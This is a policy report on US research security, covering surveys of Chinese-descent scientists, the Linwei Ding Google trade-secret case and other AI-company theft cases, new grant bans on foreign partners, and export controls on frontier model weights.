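### What happened to researchers

The most cited evidence on the initiative's effects is *Caught in the Crossfire*, a survey by Yu Xie, Xihong Lin and colleagues published in *PNAS* in 2023. The Asian American Scholar Forum, an advocacy group, ran the survey online between December 2021 and March 2022, and 1,304 scientists of Chinese descent with faculty posts at American universities responded. Of these, 72% did not feel safe as academic researchers, 42% were afraid to conduct research, and 61% had thought about leaving the United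 States. Among those who had held federal grants, 45% said they would now avoid applying for them.

The group did not draw a random sample, and people who were worried or angry had more reason to answer. The survey also took place while the initiative was running and violence against Asian Americans was in the news, and it had no comparison group of other scientists. The percentages may therefore be too high for Chinese American faculty as a whole. Even if the true figures were half as large, many people would have been frightened, including some whose work the government wanted to fund.

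Xie, Lin and colleagues also tracked departures using the addresses scientists give on their papers. About 900 scientists of Chinese descent left American institutions for foreign ones in 2010, and about 2,600 did in 2021. The share going to mainland China or Hong Kong rose from about half to two-thirds. The data don't show why they left. Departures were already rising before 2018, the number of such scientists in America had grown, and Chinese universities were offering better salaries and laboratories. The pandemic and visa restrictions also affected departures in the later years.

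*The Impact of US–China Tensions on US Science*, by Ruixue Jia, Margaret Roberts and colleagues (2024), examined more than 113,000 American scientists around the time the National Institutes of Health began investigating grant holders' foreign ties in 2018. After the investigations began, scientists who had worked with colleagues in China became less productive than those who had worked with colleagues in other countries, particularly when influential papers were given more weight. The cause could have been fear, lost collaborators or both. Many investigations also ended careers without a trial. *Science* reported in 2023 that more than 100 of the roughly 250 scientists the institutes had asked about had lost their jobs.

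These harms matter for security as well as fairness. The programme drove experienced researchers to China, which may have sped up some of the knowledge transfer it was meant to slow, though nobody knows by how much.

### The Stanford Review's report

In May 2025 the Stanford Review, a conservative student newspaper, published an investigation by Garret Molloy and Elsa Johnson into Chinese intelligence-gathering at Stanford. Their most detailed evidence concerns a man who called himself Charles Chen. He contacted a Stanford student on social media, posed as a student there himself, offered to pay for a trip to Beijing and pressed her to move the conversation to WeChat, a Chinese messaging app. Molloy and Johnson reported that he had no affiliation with the university and had approached other students, mostly women who researched China. Experts they consulted thought he probably worked for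 China's Ministry of State Security.

They also made the much broader claim that China gathers information from its students at Stanford, particularly about AI and robotics, and that some students cooperate under pressure. The evidence for this is thinner and comes largely from interviews with more than a dozen students, academics and China experts, many of them anonymous. Sources who fear for relatives in China have good reason to stay anonymous, but readers cannot check their accounts. Molloy and Johnson also cited China's 2017 intelligence law, which obliges citizens to assist the state's intelligence work, and a government scholarship whose holders must report to Chinese diplomats. Neither requirement is evidence of what a particular student has reported, which could be as little as news of a seminar that was open to everyone.

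The account of Chen is credible evidence that somebody was trying to cultivate students. The reporters' investigation identified no stolen files and led to no publicly known prosecution, so we cannot use it to estimate how much information is leaving the campus. Much of what the reporters say China wants, such as methods and the way a lab organises its work, would usually be legal for a student to share, and export controls would seldom apply. Stanford could do more by telling students what such an approach looks like and giving them someone to report it to.

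### The Google engineer

The best-documented theft from an AI company was committed by Linwei Ding, a Chinese citizen who joined Google in 2019 as a software engineer. He worked on the software that lets large groups of chips train AI models. He transferred 1,255 documents, about 14,000 pages, to a personal account between spring 2022 and spring 2023, according to Courthouse News' *Judge skeptical of economic espionage charges in ex-Google engineer’s AI secrets case*. The government said 105 of the documents contained trade secrets.

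The secrets Ding took were plans for the machinery that trains models, and the U.S. Department of Justice's *Superseding Indictment* (2025) sorts them into seven categories. These cover Google's own AI chips, the machines built around those chips and around chips Google buys, a custom network card, and the software that makes thousands of chips work as one supercomputer. None covers model weights or a training recipe.

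He copied text and screenshots from Google's internal pages into the Notes app on his work laptop, saved the notes as PDF files, and uploaded them to his own Google Drive. A member of Google's security team testified that the copying removed the author identifiers and folder names that Google's monitoring software relied on, according to The Wire China's account of the trial. Google logged the uploads, but its software for tracking transfers from company devices records about six million events a day.

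Ding had been looking for a job in China since 2020. In June 2022 Rongshu, a Beijing start-up, offered to make him its chief technology officer. When its chairman asked whether Google's internal library was confidential, Ding replied that the documents were confidential but "knowledge is not, after one [leaves] the job". Under American law, however, a trade secret that someone has memorised can still be a trade secret. Ding later left Rongshu and founded his own company, Zhisuan, to build large computing systems for AI. In November 2023 he told investors in Beijing that fewer than ten people in the world could build such a system and that he was one of them.

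The following month, Google noticed that Ding had uploaded 66 files to a personal account, and an investigator questioned him by video on 8 December. Ding, who was in China, said he had no plans to leave the company and signed a statement that he had deleted any Google material. The investigator closed the case. Ding had given his badge to an intern, who was scanning it at the California office so that Ding appeared to be there. Prosecutors described a Google system that was supposed to alert security when an employee's badge and laptop were in different places, but The Wire China reports that the company failed to flag the mismatch.

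About three weeks later, someone outside Google told the company about the Beijing presentation. Google then searched Ding's activity and quickly found the earlier uploads. He had already resigned and booked a one-way flight to Beijing for 7 January 2024. The FBI searched his home the day before the flight.

### The verdict and the sentence

In January 2026, a San Francisco jury took about three hours to find Ding guilty on seven counts of trade-secret theft and seven of economic espionage. Economic espionage, the more serious charge, requires proof that the thief intended or knew that the theft would benefit a foreign government or a body it controls. Ding had argued before the trial that the charge also required a government to have sponsored the theft. Judge Vince Chhabria disagreed because the law contains no such requirement, Courthouse News reported.

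But in August 2026 Chhabria left the theft convictions in place and overturned the seven espionage convictions, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). He overturned them largely because the government's best evidence of Ding's plans to work with Chinese state bodies dated from the autumn of 2023, but the charged thefts had ended that spring. Ding had also downloaded the files to his own computer in December, but Chhabria thought prosecutors had not presented this to the jury as a theft. MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026) quotes Chhabria's conclusion that by late 2023 Ding had merely developed "an intent to make money off the Chinese government". Chhabria also called the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", according to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal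 After IP Theft Trial*.

On 1 September Chhabria sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison, two years of supervised release and nearly $190,000 in restitution. He also fined Ding, but accounts of the amount differ. *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets* (Miller, 2026) reports $2,500, while *Ex-Google engineer booked for stealing secret AI chip technology for Chinese startup* (Business Today, 2026) reports $25,000. By comparison, Chenguang Gong, an engineer who took more than 3,600 files from a defence research company in the Los Angeles area, received 46 months after pleading guilty to one count of trade-secret theft, according to the U.S. Department of Justice. The files included technology for detecting nuclear missile launches, which presumably explains much of the difference.

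Ding is appealing, as MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft* notes. In October the State Department imposed sanctions on Zhisuan, on the start-up programme MiraclePlus, which had invested in it, and on three related investment partnerships. Voice of America's *US Sanctions Five Chinese Entities Involved in Theft of Google Trade Secrets* (2026) reports that Americans may no longer buy significant amounts of the five entities' shares or bonds. The choice of MiraclePlus is a little odd, because prosecutors had argued that Ding deceived it too, by setting up an email account in the name of a Google vice president to give himself a reference.

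It is unclear how useful the files would have been to anyone in China. Prosecutors said the files let Ding "skip huge parts of the design process", according to Bloomberg Law's *Ex-Google Worker Guilty of Stealing AI Tech for Chinese Firm* (2026), but they offered no evidence that he had sent the alleged secrets to anyone. A defence expert thought it very implausible that anyone could rebuild Google's system from the files. A recruiter had earlier told Ding that people used to Google's in-house systems might not adapt well elsewhere, which suggests that plans for those systems would also be hard to use outside Google.

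Export control would have done little to stop Ding. He was completing his application for permanent residency in 2020, and the deemed-export rule does not cover permanent residents, so Google could probably show him the documents without a licence. Taking chip designs to China would have been an ordinary export, but he was unlikely to apply for a licence when he was already deceiving Google about his whereabouts. Google could have stopped him by blocking uploads to personal accounts, or by responding when his badge was used at work while his laptop was on another continent. Narrower access might also have helped. His lawyers said that more than 160,000 employees and contractors could open many of the documents, although according to the indictment, access to the trade secrets was limited to staff whose work required it.

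### Other cases at AI companies

In August 2025 Elon Musk's AI company, xAI, sued Xuechen Li, one of its first engineers. Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Researcher Stole Trade Secrets to Take To OpenAI, Suit Says* (2025) reports the company's allegation that, just after selling about $7 million of its shares, he took secrets about its Grok models to bring to OpenAI. xAI says he admitted this in writing with a criminal lawyer present. The FBI opened an investigation, according to Beck Reed Riden's *Sarah Tishler Quoted in Ars Technica Article About xAI v. OpenAI Lawsuit*, but no criminal conviction has followed. The rival in this case was another American company, so limits on copying and early checks on departing staff would have suited it better than a rule based on nationality or destination.

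xAI also sued OpenAI for allegedly encouraging its employees to steal. A judge dismissed that suit for the second time in June 2026, without leave to try again. She held that asking new hires to talk about their past work is not the same as encouraging them to steal secrets, Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Again Defeats X.AI Trade Secrets Suit Over Code, Ex-Staff* (2026) reports. Trade-secret law is therefore much stronger against a person who copies files than against a company that hires someone for what they know.

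In February 2026 prosecutors unsealed charges against two sisters who had worked at Google and one sister's husband, all Iranian citizens. Bloomberg Law's *Ex-Googlers Charged With Stealing Phone Processor Secrets* (2026) lists 14 counts of conspiracy, trade-secret theft and destroying evidence. The alleged secrets concern the processor in Google's Pixel phones, so the case is better evidence about chip companies than about frontier AI.

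On 30 September 2026, OpenAI found a recording device wrapped in toilet paper and plugged into the back of a television in an executive conference room. Nine days later, the FBI arrested Abdulrahman Alfozan, a Saudi engineer at the company. He is charged with using or trying to use a device to intercept conversations, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026). Gioino's *FBI says an OpenAI engineer used his wife's AI chatbot* (2026) reports that he and two family members had one-way tickets to Saudi Arabia. OpenAI fired him and said it had evidence that he planned to place more devices.

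Prosecutors have not said who, if anyone, was to receive the recordings, and Alfozan has not been tried. *FBI arrests OpenAI employee accused of placing recording device* (Tucker, 2026) reports that OpenAI said it had no indication he had improperly accessed or taken weights, source code or customer data. If the allegation is true, he was trying to record executives' conversations. Searching meeting rooms for devices would have stopped this, and a camera, which that room did not have, might have too, but guarding the servers that hold a model's weights would not.

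### How much goes undetected

Many security officials see the prosecutions as a small part of a large problem. In early 2022 Christopher Wray, then the FBI's director, said the bureau had more than 2,000 open investigations into Chinese efforts to steal information and technology, and was opening a new one about every 12 hours. Ding's case supports this view. He copied files for about a year using a work laptop and an account in his own name, at a company with an unusually large security operation. Google discovered the extent of the copying only because of a tip, and Ding would probably have caught his flight if he had not given the presentation in Beijing.

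Companies also have reasons to keep quiet about a theft, since a trial exposes their security failures and may reveal the secrets to a jury. Foreign defendants can be very hard to prosecute. In July 2026 the Justice Department dropped a 15-year-old espionage case against Pangang, a Chinese state-owned company, and agreed not to refile the charges, according to Sidley's *DOJ Ends 15-Year-Old Economic Espionage Case*.

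University and civil rights groups point instead to how little the government found when it investigated academics under the China Initiative. Investigators had years, ample powers and strong encouragement from Washington, but they mostly found undisclosed jobs and incomplete forms. This is good evidence that few professors were stealing trade secrets, because investigators should have uncovered more cases if the practice had been common.

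But this evidence cannot show how much useful knowledge left the universities, because most of it could leave legally. Liu's case illustrates this best, since a student may have helped to found a rival industry without committing a crime that anyone could prove. Wray's figures have a different weakness: they count open investigations, which are only suspicions, and Hu was once the subject of one. The first view is more convincing for companies, because they have secrets that can be stolen, while the second is more convincing as a criticism of the academic prosecutions.

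Neither view provides a rate of undetected theft. Estimating one would require knowing how many people tried, but the court records include only those who got caught, who are probably not typical. Ding advertised his plans on a stage, and a camera filmed Alfozan apparently going back for his device. The known cases also involve files or equipment, which leave traces, while a method passed on from memory would leave almost none.

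None of the AI cases described here involved stolen model weights. That is only mildly reassuring, because foreign government hackers would be among the most likely thieves, and they seldom appear in American courts. Companies could get better evidence by testing their own security. Google, for instance, could ask a few trusted employees to copy marked files the way Ding did, without warning the security team, and count how many of them the team catches.

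## Conditions placed on universities and their foreign partners

Prosecutors accused most of the academics they pursued under the China Initiative of hiding foreign jobs or grants. Funding agencies have since tightened their disclosure rules, and some now refuse to pay for work with certain foreign partners. They can do this without changing the fundamental research exclusion. A professor whose grant bars her from working with a Chinese university can still publish everything she finds, and researchers at that university can read it. Her results should still count as fundamental research because the condition doesn't restrict publication.

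The conditions are harder to reconcile with NSDD-189, which lets agencies restrict unclassified research only where a statute provides for it. Congress has passed statutes for some of the bans described below, but agencies have extended others through their own policies. An agency can argue that it is only choosing what to fund.

### From disclosure to bans

President Trump signed National Security Presidential Memorandum 33 (NSPM-33) on 14 January 2021, six days before the end of his first term. It directed agencies to standardise what grant applicants disclose about their other jobs, affiliations and funding, and to require a research security programme at any institution that receives more than $50 million a year in federal science and engineering support. The Biden administration kept the policy. Its 2024 guidelines gave the programmes four parts: cybersecurity, foreign travel precautions,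 research security training and export control training.

The CHIPS and Science Act of 2022 bars federal agencies from funding researchers who take part in a "malign foreign talent recruitment programme". To count as malign, a programme must attach at least one objectionable condition to the foreign pay it offers, such as handing over unpublished American research without permission, recruiting colleagues or concealing the arrangement. Its sponsor must also be China, Russia, Iran or North Korea, an organisation based in one of them, or a programme or university that the Pentagon has listed. The Pentagon names six such programmes, five of them Chinese, including the Thousand Talents programme that recruited Charles Lieber.

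Section 117 of the Higher Education Act requires universities to report gifts and contracts worth $250,000 or more in a year from one foreign source. The Department of Education opened a new reporting portal at the start of 2026, and in February it brought in the State Department to help review the filings, according to Mayer Brown. That summer, CBS News' *Universities receive millions in funding from foreign entities* reported from these records that some of the money came from organisations on government watch lists. The Association of American Universities says flaws in the government's public dashboard could mislead people about the extent of foreign funding. The DETERRENT Act, which the House passed in March 2025, would lower the general reporting threshold to $50,000, and to zero for countries of concern.

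Gift reports can show that a university depends on a foreign sponsor. They are much less useful for tracing where knowledge goes, because they record who paid and how much, and a visiting researcher who learns a valuable method may bring no money.

### The Pentagon's list

Section 1286 of the defence authorisation act for fiscal 2019 required the Pentagon to work with universities to prevent unwanted technology transfer. It led to a public list of foreign institutions that the Pentagon considers a risk to research it funds. MeriTalk reported that the latest version, published on 23 July 2026, has 130 institutions in China, Russia and Iran. Many are military academies, but the list also includes large civilian universities such as Fudan and Shanghai Jiao Tong.

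Section 215 of the fiscal 2026 defence act bars the Pentagon from funding a university to do fundamental research in collaboration with an institution on the list. An assistant secretary can waive the ban for a particular grant on national security grounds. The Department of War (2026), as the Trump administration calls the Defense Department, goes further than the statute in its guide for officials who review grant proposals. The guide applies the ban to thirteen government lists, including the Commerce Department's Entity List of foreign organisations that face special export restrictions and the Pentagon's own list of Chinese military companies. The ban also covers research that uses equipment from a listed organisation.

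| What reviewers find | What happens to the proposal |
|---|---|
| A key researcher is taking part in a malign talent programme | No award |
| The proposed project includes a partner on one of the thirteen lists | No award |
| In the past five years, a key researcher held a post at a listed organisation or took money from a country of concern | Award possible, with safeguards |
| In the past five years, a key researcher published with someone at a listed organisation | Award possible, with safeguards |

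Under the guide, co-authorship alone should not lead to a refusal, and the definition of an affiliation leaves out students. A doctoral student in Ohio therefore doesn't endanger her professor's grant because she took her first degree at the Harbin Institute of Technology, which is on the list. The rules target institutional ties and have little effect on who can join an American lab.

### The National Science Foundation follows

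On 8 July 2026, two weeks before the Pentagon published its new list, the NSF announced that it would adopt a similar ban. Ohio State University's *NSF announces intent to prohibit funds used on select restricted party lists* says the ban covers twelve lists. Senior researchers on an NSF project may not collaborate on it with a listed organisation. The University of Rochester told its staff that this includes the organisation's employees. While the award lasts, the researchers also may not hold a post at a listed organisation or accept its research money, even for unrelated work. A professor could apparently still write a paper with a researcher at Fudan if the work used no NSF money.

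The NSF planned to start the ban in fiscal 2027, which began on 1 October, and to make researchers and their universities certify compliance when they apply, according to Northeastern University's *NSF to Bar Funded Collaboration with Entities on U.S. Restricted Parties Lists* (2026). The law firm Steptoe warns that a wrong certification could bring liability under the False Claims Act, which lets the government recover up to three times its loss from anyone who knowingly obtains federal money by a false statement. Universities will comply anyway because they need the money. The NSF gave the University of Kentucky $37.3 million in fiscal 2026 and is its second-largest federal funder, according to the university's *Forthcoming NSF Research Security Policy on Collaborations with Restricted Entities*.

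The announcement reversed the NSF's earlier approach. Two years before, Rebecca Keiser, then its head of research security and now its chief of staff, had introduced a system for weighing the risks of each proposal and argued that America could not lead in science if it was fixated on "achieving zero risk". *New NSF Policy Would Ban Most Collaborations With Chinese Scientists* (Mervis, 2026), published in *Science*, describes the change. *US National Science Foundation to ban projects with flagged Chinese institutions* (Quaggin, 2026) reports that John Moolenaar, the Michigan Republican who chairs the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party, called the ban "commendable and commonsense".

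### The audits of 30 universities

On 17 August the Pentagon announced that it had ordered 30 American universities to review their ties with institutions on the Section 1286 list and with organisations linked to renamed Confucius Institutes, which are language and culture centres funded by China. The universities had until 31 August to assess whether each collaboration exposed sensitive or export-controlled research, and to end the problematic ones. The Pentagon made their eligibility for future federal research funding depend on compliance.

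The Pentagon didn't name the universities, but an official told the Associated Press that they included Harvard, MIT and Johns Hopkins. *Pentagon orders audit of 30 universities' partnerships with foreign institutions* (Hollingsworth, 2026) also reports objections from Sarah Spreitzer, a vice president of the American Council on Education. She said the announcement implied wrongdoing without evidence. The council had helped the government create the list during Trump's first term, and most of the council's members had since moved away from partnerships with the institutions on it. She worried that universities would be blamed for partnerships that began before the list existed.

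On 19 October the Pentagon said that all 30 audited universities had dealt with the ties it had identified. *Pentagon Says All 30 Audited Universities Cut Ties With Foreign Entities* (2026) reports more than 80 "termination-related actions" in total and names seven universities, including Penn State, Virginia Tech and the University of Texas at Austin, that the department praised for going beyond the minimum. Some of the actions were precautionary and involved organisations not on the list.

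That is fewer than three actions per university, and an action isn't necessarily an active research project. If Spreitzer is right about her members, some of the 80 may have been old, unused agreements. *Moolenaar* (2026), a press release from the Select Committee on the CCP the same day, described the actions more dramatically as more than 80 terminated "collaborations" with Chinese entities, although the list also covers Russia and Iran. Neither announcement explained what the partnerships had worked on or whether anything had leaked through them.

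### How much of this concerned AI

There is no public figure for AI's share of the 80 actions, and neither the Pentagon's order nor its announced results single out AI. The Department of War's *Fiscal Year 2025 Lists Published in Response to Section 1286* is little help in estimating that share, because it gives names without research fields.

The names show that the list was not drawn up with frontier AI in mind. It includes several strong AI institutions, such as the University of Science and Technology of China and the Chinese Academy of Sciences' Institute of Computing Technology, but omits Peking University and Zhejiang University, where DeepSeek's founder studied. Tsinghua University, perhaps China's best for AI, appears only through its Center for International Security and Strategy, a policy institute that has held talks with American experts about the risks of military AI. This list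 alone would not stop the Pentagon from paying for joint research with Tsinghua's computer scientists, although it rules out funding joint research with a marine biology centre in the Russian Far East.

The other lists probably matter more for AI. The Entity List has included the AI companies SenseTime and iFlytek since 2019. In 2025 the Commerce Department added Zhipu, which develops large language models, and the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, a research institute that releases much of its work openly. An American professor on a Pentagon grant can download one of the academy's models but can't use the grant to work with the academy on improving it.

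Since May 2024, Canada's federal granting agencies have refused to fund research that would advance a listed sensitive technology, such as AI, if any of the researchers is affiliated with one of about 100 named foreign institutions. A Canadian historian, unlike a researcher working to advance AI, can therefore still get a federal grant for a project with a listed university. Covering only listed technologies makes the rule better targeted, but officials have to decide when ordinary work with AI tools starts to advance the technology itself.

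These conditions affect frontier AI mainly through professors who hold federal grants. None of them applies to a company that trains models with its own money.

### The House committee's evidence

Moolenaar's committee has based its case largely on published papers. Its 2024 report *CCP on the Quad* found about 8,800 papers that acknowledged Pentagon funding and had Chinese co-authors. More than 2,000 of them involved people affiliated with China's defence research base. *Fox in the Henhouse*, from September 2025, covered the two years to June 2025 and found about 1,400 more Pentagon-supported papers with Chinese partners, more than half of which involved organisations tied to that base. A third report, *Containment Breach*, found roughly 4,300 papers with Energy Department support over the same two years.

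In one case in the Pentagon report that comes close to AI, researchers at Arizona State University and the University of Texas had worked with Shanghai Jiao Tong and Beihang universities on decision-making under uncertainty, which the committee connected to cyber defence and electronic warfare. Other cases are in fields such as physics. Mayer Brown reports that Moolenaar and Senator Chuck Grassley wrote to NASA and the FBI in February 2026 about a Stanford professor who held a post at a high-pressure research centre belonging to China's nuclear weapons developer. The professor acknowledged Energy Department support in about 58 co-authored papers, 31 of which were with that centre.

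This is good evidence that American agencies were paying for work with institutions they had reason to avoid, sometimes after another part of the government had blacklisted them. It is weaker evidence of harm, because the papers are public and China's military could have read them whoever wrote them. A co-author also gains know-how beyond what is in the paper, which is what worried the Corson panel, but a count of papers can't measure that or what the Americans learned in return. Acknowledging a grant doesn't always mean that it paid for the joint work, since scientists often list every grant they hold.

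The reports have nonetheless changed what universities do. In 2024 and 2025, Georgia Tech, Berkeley and the University of Michigan moved to leave joint institutes in China after pressure from the committee.

### Bills that would go further

The Protecting American Research and Talent Act, introduced in both chambers in September 2025, would apply a ban like the Pentagon's to every federal agency. Universities could not receive federal money specifically for fundamental research with a covered institution. The bill would cover everything on the Section 1286 list, plus any Chinese university that does research in support of national defence. This could include Tsinghua and most of China's other leading technical universities.

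The SAFE Research Act would make funding depend on a researcher's affiliations as well as the project. *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119-8* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2025), proposed by Moolenaar, would bar agencies from funding a scientist if the scientist or a research collaborator was affiliated with a "hostile foreign entity". Researchers would stay ineligible for five years after ending a forbidden tie, unless they ended it within 90 days of the bill's passage (Zhang, 2025).

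The House put the SAFE Research Act into its defence authorisation bill for fiscal 2026. In a letter, the AAU and the Association of Public and Land-grant Universities asked the armed services committees to remove it. They argued that its definitions would cover study-abroad programmes, conferences and former students who had gone home because their visas required it. They said a five-year look-back would punish scientists for papers that were lawful when written, and agencies that were losing staff would have to process disclosures of gifts of any size. They also argued on security grounds that China now leads in some technologies, and that Americans who stop working with Chinese scientists will find out later what those scientists are doing.

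The letter's objection to retroactive punishment is strong, even though universities have an obvious interest in fewer grant conditions and its reading of the bill is about as broad as possible. A scientist can't undo a paper, and penalising one written four years ago prevents no transfer of knowledge. The letter also quoted Pentagon guidance from August 2025 that "attempts to constrain the open research environment are likely to be counterproductive", though within five months the Pentagon had issued its own wider ban.

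Congress left the SAFE Research Act out of the final bill, as AIP reported, and instead enacted the narrower limit in section 215. The universities had supported this kind of limit because it lets officials assess one project at a time.

In May 2026 Moolenaar and Senator Jim Banks introduced the *Securing Innovation and Research from Adversaries Act* (U.S. Senate, 2026), which would stop researchers at every agency from using federal awards for work with certain foreign entities. The Pentagon and the NSF have already decided on similar restrictions. The bill went to committee in both chambers.

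The defence bill for fiscal 2027 could carry any of these proposals. *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) compares the version passed by the full House with the one passed by the Senate Armed Services Committee. Congress had not produced a final text as of mid-October, and on 19 October Moolenaar was still urging it to pass his new bill. The outcome is hard to predict, since the House passed the SAFE Research Act last year and it was still dropped in negotiations over that year's defence bill.

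### What the pressure does to research

The best studies of the harm to research concern earlier pressure. One, by Jia, Roberts and colleagues, uses publications from 2010 to 2021 to examine the effects of the National Institutes of Health (NIH) investigations. It compares scientists who had Chinese collaborators with those who had other foreign ones, which removes the effect of anything that changed all international work equally, such as a general fall in travel. The drop in productivity among those with Chinese collaborators was larger in fields where the NIH had spent more and where collaboration with China had been more common. That pattern makes the investigations a likelier cause than an unrelated change, although the pandemic may have disrupted work with China in particular. In interviews, scientists described becoming reluctant to start or continue projects with Chinese collaborators.

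*Building a Wall Around Science* (2024), by Robert Flynn, Britta Glennon and colleagues, uses CVs and publication records to estimate that between 2016 and 2019 ethnically Chinese graduate students became 16% less likely to attend an American doctoral programme. Those who did attend became 4% less likely to stay after graduating. Both groups became more likely to choose another English-speaking country. The study also links rising anti-Chinese sentiment to a 2–6% fall in the output of ethnically Chinese scientists in the United States. Researchers in China cited American work less often than before, but their average productivity didn't fall as a result.

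A third study suggests that the China Initiative did harm research in China. *Does Chinese Research Hinge on US Coauthors?* (2023), by Philippe Aghion, Céline Antonin and colleagues, compared researchers in China who had worked with Americans to similar researchers who had not. After the initiative began, the first group's papers fell in quality and their co-authors were less prominent. The effect was largest for the most productive researchers and for those in fields that Americans dominated. Supporters of the bans could fairly say that the bans are meant to have this effect.

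The two findings about China are compatible because most Chinese scientists never had American partners, so cutting ties can hurt those who did while barely affecting the average. China may lose less in AI than in biology, since researchers post so many AI methods and models online that a partner is less necessary for following the field. The loss of students could hurt the United States more, given how many of its AI researchers took their first degrees in China. But none of the three studies isolates AI, and all cover a period before the 2026 bans.

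## Controls on model weights

Bans on foreign partners barely affect the companies that train the largest models, because those companies don't depend on federal grants. A government that wants to reach them can start with the weights, which are easier to control than anything else in frontier AI. The weights are one identifiable file, so an investigator can establish whether it has left the company, which is much harder with a training method. Few organisations can afford to produce such a file. OpenAI's chief executive said that GPT-4, released in 2023, cost more than $100 million to train. Copying the file takes little time or money, and nobody can recall a copy once it has left.

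Export controls on model weights are complicated mainly by companies' need to keep copies near their customers. A lab that serves Asia from a data centre in Singapore keeps its weights there too, so an export rule affects ordinary business as well as theft.

### Entry 4E091

The United States has written one general rule for weights, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, usually called the AI Diffusion Rule. The bureau issued it in January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration. Most of the rule dealt with chips, but it also added entry 4E091 to the Commerce Control List for the weights of certain advanced closed-weight models, whose developers do not release the weights.

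The entry applied to the weights of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computational operations. Sending these weights to any country required a licence, and the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) would review every application with a presumption of denial, according to Trade Compliance Resource Hub's *U.S. Tightens Controls on Advanced Computing Chips and Global AI Diffusion* (2025). There was an exception for companies based in the United States and eighteen close allies, if they met security conditions. BIS also worried that foreign customers would train such models on rented computers, so its *AI Diffusion Rule* lists this as a red flag for cloud companies.

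Weights that anyone could download were exempt because they counted as published. BIS also said it would not control any closed model less powerful than the best open one, since there is little point in restricting a model when anyone can download a better one.

### Working out the threshold

Anyone who knows the size of a model and of its training data can estimate the number of operations used to train it as 6 × parameters × training tokens. For each token, training takes about two operations per parameter (a multiplication and an addition) to make a prediction, and about four more to work out how to adjust the parameter.

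The largest version of Meta's Llama 3.1, an open-weight model from 2024, has 405 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on about 15.6 trillion tokens. Multiplying the two numbers together and then by 6 gives an estimated 3.8 × 10²⁵ training operations, a little over a third of the threshold.

Training DeepSeek's largest V4 model took an estimated 9.7 × 10²⁴ operations, about a tenth of the 10²⁶ threshold. V4 is a "mixture of experts", a design that uses only some of the parameters for each token, so the estimate multiplies the roughly 49 billion parameters used per token by 33 trillion tokens and by 6. Counting all 1.6 trillion parameters would wrongly put the model well over the threshold, at 3.2 × 10²⁶. A model trained on 33 trillion tokens would have to use about 505 billion parameters on every token to reach 10²⁶. For comparison, the table includes a model that a well-equipped university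 group might train.

| Model | Parameters used per token | Training tokens | Estimated operations | Share of threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| University model (hypothetical) | 7 billion | 2 trillion | 8.4 × 10²² | 0.08% |
| DeepSeek V4, largest version | 49 billion | 33 trillion | 9.7 × 10²⁴ | 10% |
| Llama 3.1, largest version | 405 billion | 15.6 trillion | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | 38% |

These estimates cover only the first and longest stage of training. Later stages, in which a model attempts problems and learns from its graded answers, can add a good deal to the total. The leading American companies publish none of the figures, so BIS would have had to rely on what the companies told it.

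A fixed threshold also becomes outdated quickly. If better methods keep halving the computing power needed for a given ability every eight months, by January 2027 a developer could match a 10²⁶ model of January 2025 with an eighth of the operations. V4, for example, is only months behind the leading closed models, yet 4E091 would not have covered a closed model that an American company trained with as little computing power.

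### Twenty-two months on the books

Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply. Two days before the deadline, the Commerce Department, by then under President Trump, announced that it would rescind the rule and told its enforcement staff not to apply it. But announcing a rescission doesn't legally repeal a regulation, so 4E091 stayed in the Code of Federal Regulations.

Senator Elizabeth Warren asked the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the executive branch for Congress, to look into this. In its 12 May decision, *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026), GAO concluded that the press release was itself a rule, which Commerce had to submit to Congress. The law firm Pillsbury (2026) then warned exporters that the AI Diffusion Rule was still legally in effect. The government has five years to bring an export case, so a company that had relied on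 the press release when sending weights abroad was taking some risk.

BIS formally rescinded the rule on 19 November 2026, ending the uncertainty. It kept a few of the chip provisions, as Morrison Foerster notes, but appears not to have replaced 4E091.

The weights of a closed general-purpose model are therefore now EAR99, like most unpublished training code. An American lab could apparently send them to a company in most countries, including China, without an export licence, unless the company was on a restricted-party list or the rules on military uses applied. Leading labs are unlikely to do so, because the weights are among their most valuable assets. BIS can still act against one company at a time by sending it an is-informed letter requiring a licence for particular transactions.

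### Why publishing removed the control

If an American lab had trained a model above the threshold in 2025 and a hospital in Zurich had wanted a copy for research on patient records, the lab would have needed a licence to send it. It would probably not have got one, because Switzerland was not one of the eighteen allies. But the rule allowed the lab to publish the weights on a public website, where both the hospital and the Chinese army could have downloaded them freely.

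A licence requirement cannot protect model weights once they are public. The government would have to stop the lab from publishing them, which American courts are very reluctant to allow. The judges in the Bernstein and Junger cases treated source code as speech partly because programmers read it. People cannot read weights in the same way, so the free-speech argument is weaker for them, but the government would still have to win the case in court.

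The exemption also did little to weaken the controls at first. Llama 3.1, among the largest open models of its day, was below the threshold, and the companies with the best models had no reason to release their weights just to avoid paperwork.

That last point is weaker for a company in fourth or fifth place. It earns less from its secrets and can win users and recruits by publishing, so the trouble of licensing might persuade it to publish. BIS has also set a precedent for controlling published files with its rules on some encryption software and on files for making firearms. Weights are more like a firearm file than a physics paper, because the recipient only has to run them.

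The practical objection to controlling open weights is foreign competition. A ban on publishing American weights wouldn't bind DeepSeek, and users who wanted a downloadable model would take a Chinese one. Cremean says agencies have mostly not controlled AI software because of doubts that controls would work. So the exemption seems right as long as American open models are no better than Chinese ones. It would be much harder to defend if an American company were about to publish a model far ahead of every other open one.

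### A model of who has to wait

The usual reason for keeping weights closed is to gain time. Commey (2026) points out in *Who Does Withholding Delay?* that the benefit depends on who has to wait, and models the problem mathematically.

The model has three groups. Sophisticated adversaries, such as state agencies and organised criminals, can steal weights, imitate a hosted model by training on its answers, or use a comparable foreign release. Defenders are the many organisations and volunteers who maintain and protect software. Opportunistic attackers misuse whatever is easy to get. The lab already has a model that is useful for both attack and defence, and it chooses among four policies:

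- It can keep the model on its own servers and control access.
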